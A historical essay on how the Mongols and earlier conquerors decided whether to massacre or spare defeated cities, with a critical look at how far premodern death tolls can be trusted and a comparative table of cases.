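In the thirteenth century the Mongols, nomads from the grasslands north of China, demanded tribute, troops and hostages from the peoples they approached, and told their rulers to come in person. Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206, and by 1279 his family ruled from Korea to Iraq. The Mongols killed almost everyone in some cities and let existing dynasties keep ruling other places.

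### Six obligations

In 1267 Genghis's grandson Kublai sent the ruler of what is now northern Vietnam a list of six duties. He had to come to court in person, send sons or younger brothers as hostages, register his population, supply troops, pay taxes and accept a resident overseer. Kublai's officials asked Korea for much the same, as well as army supplies and relay stations for messengers.

The duties supported each other. The Mongols used a census to decide how many soldiers and how much tax to demand, and the overseer could report a ruler who sent too little. A ruler who traveled to court was in the khan's power for months.

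The summons was short. Juvaini, a Persian historian who worked for the Mongols, writes that, unlike other kings, they did not boast of the size of their army. They wrote only that if a people refused to submit, "what know we thereof? The Ancient God, He knoweth." In 1246 Genghis's grandson Güyük sent Pope Innocent IV a letter ordering him to come with the kings of Europe and submit in person, and ended it in almost the same way.

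Güyük believed that Eternal Heaven had given the Mongols the whole world, so he considered anyone who refused to submit a rebel, even in a country the Mongols had never visited. The legal scholar White lists, among the laws attributed to Genghis, a ban on making peace with any people that had not submitted, though no full copy of these laws survives. It is unclear whether Genghis himself claimed the world. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the first certain evidence of the claim comes from his successors' ultimatums in the 1240s. The historian David Morgan has suggested that the Mongols came to believe it only when they noticed that they were conquering everyone. If so, the belief explains Güyük's letter better than it explains Genghis's own wars.

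### Otrar and the towns of the Syr Darya

Genghis's war in the west began after the governor of Otrar, a frontier city in what is now Kazakhstan, killed the merchants of a caravan from Mongolia in 1218 and seized their goods. The governor served Muhammad, the shah of Khwarazm, who ruled most of Iran and Central Asia. Genghis sent envoys to protest, and Muhammad killed one of them. The Mongols invaded in 1219.

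The governor of Otrar knew he could expect no mercy and held the city for five months. One of his commanders, Qaracha, wanted to surrender. When the governor refused, Qaracha led most of his men out by night, and the Mongols captured him. Genghis's sons told Qaracha that a man who had betrayed his master could not be loyal to them, and they executed him and his companions. The governor fought on in the citadel for another month, and by the end he was throwing bricks from the palace roof. The Mongols took him alive and killed him later. They kept the surviving craftsmen and common people to practise their trades or work in later sieges.

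How the Mongols treated smaller towns depended closely on how the towns received them. At Sughnaq the inhabitants killed Hasan Hajji, a Muslim merchant whom Genghis's eldest son Jochi had sent to persuade them to submit. Jochi's troops took the town after seven days, killed nearly everyone and put Hasan's son in charge of the survivors. The people of Jand shut their gates but did not fight. Jochi's men killed a few leading citizens who had been insolent to an envoy, and kept everyone else outside the town for nine days while looting the houses.

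Nur, on the way to Bukhara, surrendered after some hesitation. Its people kept their livestock and whatever they needed for farming, but had to leave their houses as they were for the army to plunder. Genghis asked how much tax they had paid the shah and demanded the same amount, 1,500 dinars, half of which they raised from the women's earrings.

### Bukhara and Samarkand

Genghis reached Bukhara early in 1220. Most of its garrison left the city and died fighting near the river Oxus, and the citizens then opened the gates. Genghis summoned the richest men and assigned Mongol or Turkish officers to collect their money and keep the soldiers from molesting them. Some of the shah's troops still held the citadel, so Genghis burned much of the city to drive them out and forced the townspeople to go ahead of his own men in the attack.

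Many of the shah's soldiers came from the Qanqli, a Turkic people. When the citadel fell, the Mongols killed every Qanqli male taller than the butt of a whip. Juvaini puts the dead at more than 30,000. Genghis spared the other inhabitants but took the fit young men to help attack Samarkand.

Samarkand's defenders fought the Mongols for two days. The next morning the city's chief judge and leading cleric went out to surrender. The Mongols let these two men and the people under their protection, more than 50,000 by Juvaini's count, stay in their homes. They drove everyone else out while they plundered the city, and killed anyone they found hiding.

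The Mongols then stormed the citadel and separated the Turkish soldiers from the Iranians. To calm the Turks, they shaved the front of their heads in the Mongol style, as if enlisting them. That night the Mongols killed them all. The next day they sorted the surviving population. Genghis gave 30,000 craftsmen to his sons and relatives and took about as many young men for siege work. The rest could go home but had to pay 200,000 dinars.

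Craftsmen were valuable and could work anywhere. The young men filled in moats and drew the defenders' arrows, which reduced Mongol losses. Taking them also left their home towns with fewer men who could revolt. Professional soldiers had the worst prospects, because the Mongols were about to move on and did not want to guard them or leave them behind. Bai Qi had faced the same problem at Changping. Even a city that surrendered could therefore lose a large part of its population. The Mongols returned to Samarkand several times for more men, and Juvaini says these levies completed its ruin.

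### Merv and Nishapur

Muhammad fled west and died on an island in the Caspian Sea. In 1221 Genghis sent his youngest son, Tolui, to conquer Khurasan, a rich region that covered north-eastern Iran and parts of Turkmenistan and Afghanistan.

The leaders of Merv had already provoked the Mongols by cutting a cleric to pieces for secretly supporting them. After a Mongol detachment attacked the city and lost, the leaders also paraded sixty prisoners through the streets and executed them. Tolui arrived in February, spent six days inspecting the walls and drove back two sorties on the seventh. The governor then asked for mercy, and Tolui made him reassuring promises.

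Tolui broke them and ordered the whole population of Merv onto the plain, which took four days. He kept 400 craftsmen and some of the children, and divided the rest among his troops to kill, three or four hundred to each man. Many of the killers were levies from other conquered towns. Juvaini writes that those from nearby Sarakhs were especially cruel because Merv's leaders had helped kill the judge of Sarakhs. Medieval writers put the death toll at over a million, which can hardly be right.

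More killings followed when later Mongol detachments found people who had hidden and then returned to Merv. On one occasion, a man with the troops gave the Muslim call to prayer, and the troops seized everyone who came out of hiding to answer it.

Nishapur first submitted to the Mongols in 1220. Its leaders gave food to the Mongol generals chasing the shah. The generals told them to pull down the city's walls, then moved on. False reports that the shah was winning later encouraged the city to resist, and in November an arrow from the walls killed Toghachar, Genghis's son-in-law. When Tolui arrived the following April, the chief judge came out to offer tribute, but Tolui refused it and did not let him return. After storming the city, Tolui ordered his men to leave nothing alive, not even the cats and dogs. Toghachar's widow, a daughter of Genghis, rode in with her escort to kill the remaining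 people, except for 400 craftsmen whom the Mongols kept.

### The two falls of Herat

Herat, in what is now western Afghanistan, fell to the Mongols twice within about a year. According to an article in *Indian Antiquary Vol 13*, Tolui first sent an envoy to demand that its ruler and leading men come out to him in person. The shah's governor killed the envoy. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Herat iii. History, Medieval Period* reports that the governor then died in the fighting and the townspeople surrendered. Tolui killed the garrison, reportedly 12,000 men, but spared everyone else and left officials to govern the city.

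Later in 1221, Muhammad's son Jalal al-Din defeated a Mongol army at Parwan, north of Kabul. When the news reached Herat, the people killed Tolui's officials in the Great Mosque. According to the historian Peter Jackson's *Eljigidei* in Encyclopaedia Iranica, Genghis sent the general Eljigidei with 80,000 men to raze the city and exterminate its people. Herat fell in the summer of 1222 after six or seven months. The killing lasted eight days, and 2,000 horsemen later went back to look for survivors.

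Most of this comes from Sayf Heravi, a local chronicler who wrote about a century later and gave impossibly high death tolls. The basic sequence is still useful because it shows how the Mongols responded to two different provocations from the same city. In 1221 the city killed an envoy and fought, and most of its people survived. The Mongols tried to kill everyone there in 1222, after it had rebelled as a subject city while an enemy army was in the field.

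Balkh, further north, may have had a similar history. Juvaini says that its leaders submitted but that Genghis killed the population anyway, because Jalal al-Din was still at large. The historian Ibn al-Athir, writing within about ten years of the invasion, says that the Mongols spared Balkh when it surrendered. A Chinese traveller who passed the city in 1222 wrote that its people had recently rebelled and that dogs were still barking in the empty streets. Juvaini probably merged a surrender and a later revolt into one event. If he did the same elsewhere, some of the Mongols' apparent broken promises were punishments for rebellion, though his detailed account of Merv is hard to explain this way.

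### Why the Mongols killed

Many historians explain the massacres as a way of saving Mongol lives. The whole Mongol population was perhaps 700,000 at Genghis's death in 1227 (Pow 2012, *Deep Ditches and Well-built Walls*), so the Mongols could not easily replace men lost in assaults. White also thinks they used brutal tactics to reduce their casualties and increase their profits. If one massacre persuaded several other cities to surrender, it could spare the Mongols much fighting.

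It is harder to show that terror had this effect. Merv and Nishapur fought even though they knew what had happened at Bukhara and Samarkand. The article in *Indian Antiquary* notes that Khurasan's large cities resisted less sturdily than its small fortresses, but attributes this to the number of people inside, who needed food and clamoured for terms. When the Mongols invaded Hungary in 1241, a churchman named Roger saw people so frightened that they could not lift their weapons. Yet many fortresses held out, and Pow argues that they were the main reason the Mongols left the next year. Other historians point to the death of the Great Khan Ögedei, Genghis's son and successor, or to a shortage of pasture. Fear seems to have helped the Mongols most where people had no strong walls.

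Revenge mattered at Sughnaq and Nishapur, and again in 1223, when Russian princes killed Mongol envoys before a battle on the river Kalka. The Mongols won, and the prince of Kiev surrendered after the Mongols promised not to shed his blood. They laid him and other captives under a wooden platform and feasted on top of it until the men suffocated. White connects this method with a Mongol taboo on spilling royal blood. But the Mongols did not always take revenge on a whole city for the killing of an envoy. Tolui spared most of the people of Herat even though their governor had killed one.

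The idea of rebellion against Heaven also doesn't explain why the Mongols punished some refusals far more heavily than others, since it made every refusal a crime. White puts more weight on what he calls the "great principle" of keeping one's word. Herat and Nishapur had both submitted and then fought, so on this view they had broken their word as well as defied the khan. The Mongols did not always keep their own word, for example at Merv.

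Timothy May, a historian of the Mongol army, offers a more strategic explanation and compares these invasions to a tsunami. The Mongols devastated a wide area, then withdrew and kept only part of it, leaving a ruined belt from which no enemy could easily attack them. This fits Khurasan after 1222, when they held the lands beyond the Oxus firmly but governed little to the south. However, the Mongols probably did not plan this ruin from the start, because they had first appointed officials and accepted supplies in several of these cities. The revolts seem to have changed their minds. Genghis was thousands of kilometres from home and faced Jalal al-Din in front of him, while rebels in the cities behind him were killing the men he had left in charge. He did not have enough Mongols to garrison all these cities.

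### The Uighurs and Korea

The Uighurs, a Turkic people who lived in the oasis towns of what is now north-western China, submitted before any Mongol army reached them. In 1209 their ruler, Barchuq, killed the overseer his previous overlords had imposed on him and offered his loyalty to Genghis. Genghis promised him a daughter in marriage, and Barchuq led his own troops in the war against Khwarazm.

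The Uighurs also brought literacy, which the Mongols lacked. The Mongols had adopted the Uighur script in 1204, and Genghis ordered Mongol children to learn it from Uighur teachers. Uighur scribes then found work across the empire. Barchuq's family kept its throne, but only with the Great Khan's approval. In the early 1250s Genghis's grandson Möngke condemned a Uighur ruler to death for plotting. The ruler's brother beheaded him and received his title.

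Korea's kings reached a comparable position after decades of war. Korea began paying the Mongols tribute in 1219. A Mongol envoy was killed on his way home from Korea in 1225, and the Mongols invaded in 1231. Their demands at one point included 10,000 otter skins, 20,000 horses, and children and craftsmen as slaves. The Ch'oe family of generals, who controlled the king, moved the court to Kanghwa, an island just off the west coast. *Goryeo under Mongol rule* notes that the Ch'oe leader was willing to send tribute, but not to accept overseers, send royal hostages or return to the old capital.

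The Mongols could not take the island, so they repeatedly attacked the mainland. According to the official Korean history, they carried off more than 200,000 people in 1254 alone. In 1258 rivals killed the last Ch'oe ruler, and the next year the crown prince travelled to China to submit. He arrived as Kublai was about to fight a brother for the Mongol throne. Kublai needed support, so he welcomed the prince and let the Korean dynasty survive.

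The prince's son married one of Kublai's daughters. Buell (2017), in *Korea as Part of the Mongolian World*, calls Korea a "son-in-law state" and argues that it used its connections at court to gain wealth and influence. Korea also had to help Kublai attack Japan. According to *Goryeo under Mongol rule*, it provided 5,000 men and 770 ships with their crews for the invasion of 1274, and 10,000 men and 900 ships for a second in 1281. Both invasions failed. The Mongol court continued to influence who ruled Korea. Robinson, in *Korea and the Fall of the Mongol Empire*, writes that the last Great Khan to rule China judged candidates for the throne by their social skills, character and commitment to the empire.

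Korea resisted for much longer than Nishapur, but it had an island that the Mongols could not reach and, later, ships that they wanted. It also submitted when Kublai could gain more from an ally than from another punitive campaign.

### Yelü Chucai's tax plan

The Mongols had more trouble deciding what to do with northern China, where they had been fighting since 1211. Some Mongol nobles saw no use for its farmers. Soon after Ögedei became Great Khan in 1229, one of them proposed getting rid of the Chinese and turning their fields into pasture.

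Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser who had served the previous rulers of northern China, answered that taxes on land, trade, salt, alcohol, iron and other products could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and more than 400,000 sacks of grain every year. Ögedei let him try. Yelü set up ten tax offices staffed largely by Chinese scholars, and in 1231 he laid out the first year's silver and silk in front of the khan. Ögedei was delighted and made him head of the secretariat.

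Yelü used the same argument in 1233, when Kaifeng was about to fall. The general Sübedei wanted to kill the city's inhabitants, because by Mongol custom the people of a city that shot arrows or stones at its besiegers forfeited their lives. Yelü told Ögedei that the army had fought for years to win land and people, and that land without people was useless. When Ögedei hesitated, Yelü added that the best craftsmen and richest families had all gathered in the city. Ögedei then limited the killing to the defeated royal clan. According to Yelü's official biography, 1.47 million people were living in Kaifeng.

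That biography draws on a eulogy, so it may give Yelü too much credit. Mongol commanders already spared craftsmen, and others at court probably saw that taxpayers were worth keeping. But most of the people on the plain at Merv were not craftsmen, and Yelü offered the Mongols a way to profit from ordinary farmers and shopkeepers too. His success also put these people at risk of overtaxation. In 1239 the merchant Abd al-Rahman offered to collect 2.2 million ounces of silver, twice the existing tax. Yelü objected that this would ruin the population, but Ögedei accepted, and Yelü lost most of his influence.

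### Hülegü and Baghdad

In the early 1250s Möngke, now Great Khan, sent his younger brother Hülegü to complete the conquest of Iran and the lands to its west. In a passage White quotes, Möngke told him to "treat with kindness and good will every man who submits" and to humiliate anyone who resisted.

Hülegü's first major opponents were the Nizari Ismailis, a Shia community known in Europe as the Assassins, who held a network of mountain castles in Iran. Their young leader, Khurshah, surrendered in 1256. Hülegü treated him well and used him to persuade other garrisons to open their gates. Once most of the castles had fallen, Hülegü no longer needed him. The Mongols killed Khurshah on his way back from a visit to Mongolia and massacred many of his followers who had also surrendered.

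In 1257 Hülegü ordered al-Musta'sim, the caliph of Baghdad and nominal head of the Sunni Muslim world, to demolish his walls, fill in his moat and come in person or send his chief ministers. The caliph refused and warned Hülegü that God protected his dynasty. The Mongols attacked in late January 1258 and soon captured part of the wall. The caliph came out of the city with his sons on 10 February.

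Rashid al-Din, a Persian historian who later served Hülegü's descendants as chief minister, writes that Hülegü told the caliph to have the people lay down their arms and leave the city. When they came out, the Mongols killed them. A contemporary chronicle quoted in Hatanaka's *More Than Strategy* describes forty days of killing, plunder and enslavement, while Rashid al-Din says the massacre ended after about a week. The caliph had surrendered too late to claim mercy under the custom of siege, but the people who disarmed on his orders had reason to expect it.

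The Mongols killed the caliph, probably by rolling him in a carpet and trampling him to avoid spilling his blood. They generally spared Baghdad's Christians; Hülegü's chief wife was also a Christian. Hülegü kept the caliph's chief minister in office, and his officials had the dead buried and the markets reopened. In 1259 Hülegü made Juvaini governor of the city.

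## How far the death tolls can be trusted

In a 1262 letter seeking an alliance with Louis IX of France against Egypt, Hülegü claimed to have killed more than 200,000 people at Baghdad. Later writers put the number at 800,000 or more. There is no sign that anybody counted the dead. Most premodern death tolls have no better basis, but historians can check some against the size of a city, the food an army needed or the bones in the ground.

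### Why the numbers went wrong

ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a historian's blog post on ancient population figures, begins with the question of whether anyone counted. Many ancient totals are stock numbers that meant "a lot", as "a million" often does in everyday English.

Victors had good reasons to exaggerate death tolls. To qualify for a triumph, a Roman general had to kill a minimum number of enemies, which ancient writers cited by Hulot put at 5,000, 6,000 or 10,000. A law of 62 BC confirmed that he also had to swear his count was true, so the Senate presumably had reason to doubt some counts. A high death toll could also frighten the next enemy or impress a possible ally.

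The defeated and their descendants exaggerated too, out of grief or to blame the rulers who had failed them. Juvaini could have had both sides' motives, since he worked for the Mongols but came from Khurasan, a region they had ruined.

Copyists also introduced errors. Caesar's figure of 430,000 Usipetes and Tencteri is written in Latin as CCCCXXX thousand, so a scribe who dropped one C would have lowered it by 100,000. The late Roman writer Orosius gives 440,000, which has one more X. The number of prisoners Athens executed after the revolt of Mytilene may contain a similar error.

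Other killings have no recorded toll. In *Numbers come from somewhere*, Poss quotes Caesar's biographer Adrian Goldsworthy, who notes that Caesar often gave no casualty figures for the civil war. A Roman general could boast of killing Gauls but not of killing fellow citizens. Chroniclers also paid more attention to cities than to villages, and they seldom counted people who starved after an army burned their crops. The recorded toll of a famous massacre may therefore be far too high even when the recorded toll of the whole war is too low.

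### Merv: 1.3 million people in six square kilometres

Juvaini writes that a cleric and some companions spent thirteen days and nights counting the dead at Merv after the massacre of 1221. By his account they counted more than 1.3 million, not including people killed in the villages and the desert. That is about 100,000 bodies a day, or more than one every second without a break. It looks as if someone guessed a daily count and multiplied it by thirteen.

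Merv was also too small to hold 1.3 million people. The medieval city covered roughly 600 hectares, including its walled suburbs, so it would have needed more than 2,100 people per hectare, over seven times the density of Manhattan today. Premodern cities of low houses usually had 100 to 200 people per hectare, which would give Merv a normal population of 60,000 to 120,000. Refugees had crowded in from the countryside, but even if they tripled the higher figure, the city would have held 360,000 people.

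Ibn al-Athir's figure of 700,000 dead is also too high for a city of that area, though by less. The area gives only a rough upper limit, because nobody knows how many refugees arrived or how many people escaped. A toll of 100,000 would still mean the Mongols killed most of the people in a large city.

### Changping: food, men and burial pits

Sima Qian's figure of 400,000 prisoners at Changping is harder to rule out. At a kilogram of grain each, 400,000 men needed 400 tonnes a day, or 800 half-tonne cartloads. If the round trip over the mountains from Handan took twenty days, Zhao needed 16,000 carts on the road at any time, not counting those carrying food for the drivers and oxen. Qin had to feed its own army in the same highlands. Both states could conscript huge numbers of labourers, so supplying the armies was perhaps possible for a few weeks, but they faced each other for months.

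Zhao's population makes the figure of 400,000 dead less likely. The seven warring states may have had twenty million people in total, and three million is a reasonable guess for Zhao, including 800,000 to 900,000 men aged 15 to 60. Zhao would have lost nearly half of these men, yet it held its capital against Qin from the year after the massacre and defeated Yan nine years after the massacre. A state could survive such a loss, but it could hardly have fought so well afterward.

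In 1995 archaeologists excavated a burial pit at Yonglu, a village on the battlefield. It contained the remains of about 130 people, mostly men of fighting age. At that rate, 400,000 bodies would fill about 3,000 pits. Archaeologists have located others nearby, but far fewer than that. Many of the dead had cuts, arrow wounds or smashed skulls, so they were probably dead before they were buried. This contradicts the popular tradition that Bai Qi buried his prisoners alive.

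The pit is not enough to establish the total, because farmers may have destroyed others over 2,200 years and the bones do not show whether a man died in battle or after he surrendered. A massacre of some tens of thousands would fit Zhao's recovery better than Sima Qian's figure does, but this is inferred from what Zhao did next, not from a count of the dead.

### Caesar's 430,000

Caesar put the total number of Usipetes and Tencteri he faced in 55 BC at 430,000, but Appian writes in *Gallic History* that the Romans killed 400,000 of them.

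Hulot thinks a population of 430,000 is not improbable for two peoples together, and compares it with the figure for the Helvetii, a people from what is now Switzerland. But both figures come from Caesar. He says in *Bellum Gallicum* 1.29 that his men found tablets in the Helvetian camp listing 368,000 people from five groups, of whom 92,000 could bear arms. Dickinson College Commentaries, an online edition of Latin texts, points out that 92,000 is exactly a quarter of the total. A real count probably wouldn't produce such an exact fraction, so someone may have calculated one number from the other.

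Caesar's own account gives a better check. He writes that the Usipetes and Tencteri spent the rest of the winter living on food they had taken from the Menapii, a people near the mouth of the Rhine. He put the Menapian contribution to a joint Belgic army two years earlier at 7,000 men. If fighting men made up a quarter of the population, as among the Helvetii, there were 28,000 Menapii, and their stores would have had to feed fifteen times their own number. Even if the Menapii sent only a third of their fighting men, the newcomers would have outnumbered them five to one.

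It is hard to believe that Caesar's army killed 430,000 people, just as it is hard to believe that so many could have been fed. Hulot points out that killing even tens of thousands of people with hand weapons in one day is very difficult, and that the pursuit scattered the victims over a long distance. Even Polybius's figure for the dead at Cannae, where Hannibal had surrounded his enemy, is only about 70,000. The Usipetes and Tencteri also survived as peoples, and in 16 BC they crossed the Rhine again and helped defeat a Roman army. Hulot therefore accepts Goldsworthy's suggestion that they were living in several camps and that Caesar attacked only some of them. The historian Catherine Gilliver calls 430,000 absurd but thinks the Romans probably killed tens of thousands.

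Reducing a figure like this does not make it reliable. Archaeologists at VU University Amsterdam suggested that 150,000 to 200,000 people were present and that 60 or 70 per cent of them died, which makes 90,000 to 140,000 dead. The historian David Henige objected to this kind of reasoning in work on Caesar's figures and on the population of the Americas before Columbus. In *Numbers From Nowhere*, he argues that extrapolation is entirely subjective, "however masked it may be by arithmetic". If the original number was invented, a reduced version of it has no better basis. The same objection applies to any precise total from the calculations above, which can show that a figure is too high but not what the right one was.

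The finds from Kessel, where Nico Roymans of VU University places the massacre, do little to establish the death toll. Karwansaray Publishers' *Caesar in Holland* summarises the archaeologist Evert van Ginkel's case against the identification. Dredgers brought up about 650 pieces of human bone. Of 32 with radiocarbon dates, 17 belong to the Late Iron Age, a period of two centuries that includes 55 BC, and the rest range from earlier prehistory to the twelfth century AD. The same stretch of river produced more than 100,000 animal bones, including 10,000 from horses, and archaeologists had long interpreted it as a place for offerings. In March 2015, nine months before Roymans announced the discovery, *Caesar in Gaul* (Roymans and Fernández-Götz, 2015) listed Kessel among the region's cult places. Some of the wounded people may still have been Caesar's victims, since a cult place could also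 receive the remains of a battle. But Archaeology magazine's report on the announcement states as fact that Caesar slaughtered more than 100,000 people, which neither the bones nor his own text can show.

Roymans and Fernández-Götz propose looking for empty farms instead of mass graves, because a sudden fall in population should leave traces across a whole region. They tried this on the Eburones, whose name Caesar wanted to wipe out. Pollen from around Cologne seems to show fewer people and more trees around the middle of the first century BC. Further west, most native settlements of the Roman period were apparently founded several decades later. But some house types and cult places continued, so the land was never completely empty. The test cannot distinguish people who died from those who fled or whom the Romans sold, and the dating is too imprecise to tie the decline to a single campaign.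 The evidence still supports Caesar's claim of devastation better than the finds at Kessel support his figure of 430,000.

The reported death toll for the whole Gallic war grew over time. Velleius, writing about eighty years after the war, gives more than 400,000 dead. Plutarch, writing several decades after Velleius, gives a million dead and a million captured, figures that *Caesar's Gallic Genocide* calls "miraculously balanced numbers".

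### What "destroyed" meant in Greece

Ancient writers exaggerated damage to buildings as well as deaths. A 2021 volume edited by Sylvian Fachard and Edward Harris compares written reports of destroyed Greek cities with what excavators have found. Its online appendix (Fachard, Pernet and colleagues 2021, in *The Destruction and Survival of Cities*) covers mainland Greece, the Aegean islands and western Asia Minor. For each reported destruction, it lists the ancient sources, the physical damage, the fate of the population, the archaeological evidence, the first signs of recovery and whether the city disappeared as a political community. The compilers left out Thessaly, Crete, southern Italy and some other regions, but they do not think including them would change the overall pattern.

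The first 26 entries in the tables cover fourteen cities in Attica, Euboea and Boeotia. The compilers mark the city as surviving in 25 of them. The exception is Haliartos, which Rome besieged and destroyed in 171 BC. The Romans sold 2,500 people into slavery and gave the land to Athens, but a generation later an exile still called himself a Haliartian.

Haliartos also has an entry for a destruction that never happened. The travel writer Pausanias reported that the Persians burned it during Xerxes's invasion, but excavators found no trace of a fire from that time. He apparently confused the Persians with Perseus, the Macedonian king whom Rome was fighting in 171.

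"Destroyed" could mean very different things. At Tanagra in 457 BC, the Athenians pulled down only the city walls. Plutarch writes that an enemy army destroyed Lebadeia and looted its oracle in 86 BC, but the Roman general Sulla was receiving prophecies from that oracle soon afterwards. Sulla took Athens the same year, and later writers described a massacre and the ruin of the city. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The destruction of cities in the ancient Greek world* (2023) reports that excavators found serious damage in some districts but no mass graves, and that the Athenians were honouring Sulla within a few years. The honours are weak evidence of how many he killed, since survivors had good reason to flatter him.

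Destroying a city completely took a lot of work, and armies did it only when someone had decided to remove the city for good. Among the well-excavated sites, Corinth comes closest to complete destruction. After 146 BC, carts left wheel tracks across its ruined monuments, though some people still visited or lived there.

But a city could recover without its original people. Thebes killed or enslaved the people of Orchomenos in 364 BC and gave the city to new settlers, so the tables count it as a survivor. Fernández-Götz and Raja (2026) argue in *Urbicide* that ancient cities often outlasted their inhabitants. The recovery rate therefore shows that writers exaggerated the end of cities, but it is much weaker evidence that they exaggerated the killing.

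### Mongol deaths in modern rankings

Modern readers encounter inflated or misunderstood figures in rankings of history's worst atrocities. In *The Great Big Book of Horrible Things* (2011), Matthew White, a librarian who collects estimates of death tolls, put the toll of the Mongol conquests at 40 million, equal to the toll under Mao Zedong and lower only than that of the Second World War. Totals this large depend mainly on China, where the registered population fell from about 120 million before the conquest to about 60 million in 1300. Historians disagree about how many of the missing had died. Some had probably fled or become dependants of Mongol lords, and others lived where officials no longer kept good records.

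The psychologist Steven Pinker used White's figures in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to argue that violence has declined. He scaled each toll to the world population of the mid-twentieth century, which raised the toll of the Mongol conquests from 40 million to 278 million. Scaling makes sense for comparing the risk to an average person, but it also multiplies errors. If the original Mongol figure is 10 million too high, the scaled one is about 70 million too high.

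The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China ranked first in Pinker's scaled list, with 36 million deaths. That figure is the difference between census counts of about 53 million people before the rebellion and about 17 million after it, when the government had lost control of many provinces. Pinker acknowledged that it was controversial, and White reduced it to 13 million in his book.

In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb allowed for uncertainty in the death tolls. They gathered low and high estimates of the dead for more than 500 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. For each conflict, they repeatedly drew a random number between the two estimates to see whether their results changed. They also removed conflicts at random to mimic the effect of unrecorded wars.

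They then had to deal with a few enormous wars that account for most of the deaths. The usual statistical tools for such data assume that there is no upper limit, but no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb replaced each toll *y* with

*z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*)),

where *L* is the smallest toll they included and *H* is the world's population. For almost every real war *z* is nearly the same as *y*, but it rises without limit as *y* approaches *H*. They could then fit the usual model to *z* and convert the answer back. The average toll to expect came out considerably higher than the average of past wars, because the sample is too short to contain the worst cases. They found no trend in the time between very large wars, which undermines Pinker's claim of a decline.

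Drawing each war's death toll at random from between two estimates shows that a conclusion about wars in general can hold even when the data on individual wars are bad, but it doesn't correct those data. The method helps only if the true toll lies between the two estimates, and for the Mongols both estimates may rest on the same chroniclers and the same defective census.

### Who died is easier to establish than how many

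Juvaini and Ibn al-Athir give death tolls for Merv that differ by 600,000, but both describe the Mongols driving the population out of the city and killing it. Sources often agree in this way on what happened but not on how many died. A survivor could see whether soldiers were killing only men, or sparing craftsmen, but could not count a crowd. The sources are therefore usually good evidence that a massacre happened and of whom the killers chose, but poor evidence of the total. The dead in the Yonglu pit, mostly men of military age, also fit this pattern.

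The best physical evidence of Mongol killing comes from Yaroslavl, a Russian town on the Volga that fell in February 1238. Excavators found more than 300 people in nine pits, many of them women and children, with wounds from weapons. In 2019 a team led by the archaeologist Asya Engovatova reported DNA evidence that three of the dead were a grandmother, her daughter and her grandson. Remains of blowfly larvae showed that the bodies lay unburied until the weather warmed in late May or June. The Russian chronicles give no death toll for Yaroslavl and only list it among the towns that the Mongols took.

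## What decided between killing and keeping

Historians can compare victors' choices even where the death tolls are too unreliable to use. The table compares thirteen such choices. Its entries for value and cost of control are rough judgements and may be biased by hindsight, since it is easy to call a population valuable after learning that the victor kept it.

| Case | Value alive | Cost of control | Timing of surrender | Earlier revolt | Onlookers | Takers for the land | Outcome |
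|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, 701 BC | High: tribute | Low after losing territory | Paid before an assault | Yes | Other Levantine kings | Philistines, for part of it | Kept its king |
| Mytilene, 427 BC | High: farm rents | Low once disarmed | After a siege | Yes | Athens's subjects | Athenian landlords | Most people spared |
| Scione, 421 BC | Modest | Low | After a long siege | Yes | Athens's subjects | Plataeans | Men killed, others enslaved |
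| Melos, 416 BC | Modest | Low | After a siege | No | Athens's subjects, neutrals | 500 Athenians | Men killed, others enslaved |
| Athens, 404 BC | High: a check on Thebes | High | After a blockade | No | Sparta's allies | None ready | Disarmed and spared |
| Thebes, 335 BC | Modest | High with Alexander in Asia | Taken by storm | Yes | Other Greek cities | Neighbouring cities | Razed, people sold |
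| Changping, 260 BC | Low | Very high | After 46 days cut off | In part | Zhao and its neighbours | Not applicable | Nearly all killed |
| Capua, 211 BC | High: farmers | Low without its council | After a siege | Yes | Rome's other allies | Roman state, as landlord | Leaders killed, many others stayed |
| Carthage, 149–146 BC | Falling: payments ending | High: likely to recover | Before any fighting, then resisted | Broke its treaty | Other African cities | Utica | Destroyed, survivors sold |
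| Herat, 1221 | Modest | Low at first | After its governor died | No | Cities of Khurasan | None | Garrison killed, others spared |
| Herat, 1222 | Modest | High: enemy army in the field | After six or seven months | Yes | Cities of Khurasan | None | Nearly all killed |
| Kaifeng, 1233 | High: taxes and crafts | Moderate | After a siege | No | Northern China | None | Royal clan killed, others spared |
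| Korea, 1259 | High: ships and troops | High: island capital | After decades of war | Had paid tribute, then resisted | Kublai's rivals | None | Kept its dynasty |

### Which factors track the outcome

The outcome depended most on whether somebody else could take over the land. Of the five cities in the table that a victor destroyed, four had new owners ready to move in, and newcomers did not replace the farmers in any of the places that survived. But settlers were probably seldom the whole reason. Athenians could have farmed most of Lesbos themselves but chose to collect rent instead. A victor could also decide to destroy a city first and look for settlers afterwards. Fachard and colleagues record that after Sparta and its allies took Plataea in 427 BC, exiles from Megara and friendly Plataeans lived there for a year before the victors razed it.

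Conquerors often killed defeated peoples who would have been hard to control, as at Thebes and Changping. Some Romans stated the connection openly. The historian Myles Lavan, in *Devastation*, quotes the emperor Augustus's boast that he preferred to preserve foreign peoples he "could safely pardon". Arrian, while governing Cappadocia in what is now eastern Turkey in the 130s AD, wrote that the Sannoi, a people near the Black Sea who had stopped paying tribute, would either pay again or be eliminated. Lavan studies how Romans presented such violence, so these statements are better evidence of which reasons they thought respectable than of what they did.

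Earlier revolt is a weaker guide. Scione and Thebes were destroyed after rebelling, but Jerusalem, Mytilene and Capua also rebelled and were treated differently. The effect of revolt is clearest at Herat, which the Mongols first spared and then, within about a year, massacred for rebelling. Early surrender probably protected people more often than the table suggests, because chroniclers wrote little about places such as Sardis and Nur, which opened their gates and survived. The presence of onlookers explains little by itself, since every victor in the table had some.

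Three cases fit badly. Melos had never been an Athenian subject, would have been easy to hold and could have paid tribute, as Athens's own envoys pointed out. Carthage surrendered before the fighting began and gave up its weapons and its leaders' sons. Athens had fought Sparta for most of 27 years and was hard to hold, and some of Sparta's main allies wanted it destroyed, but Sparta spared it. In each case the victor was thinking about more than revenue. Sparta could use Athens against Thebes, Rome feared what Carthage might become, and Athens apparently wanted to make an example of Melos more than it wanted a small island's tribute.

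### Olson's settled bandit

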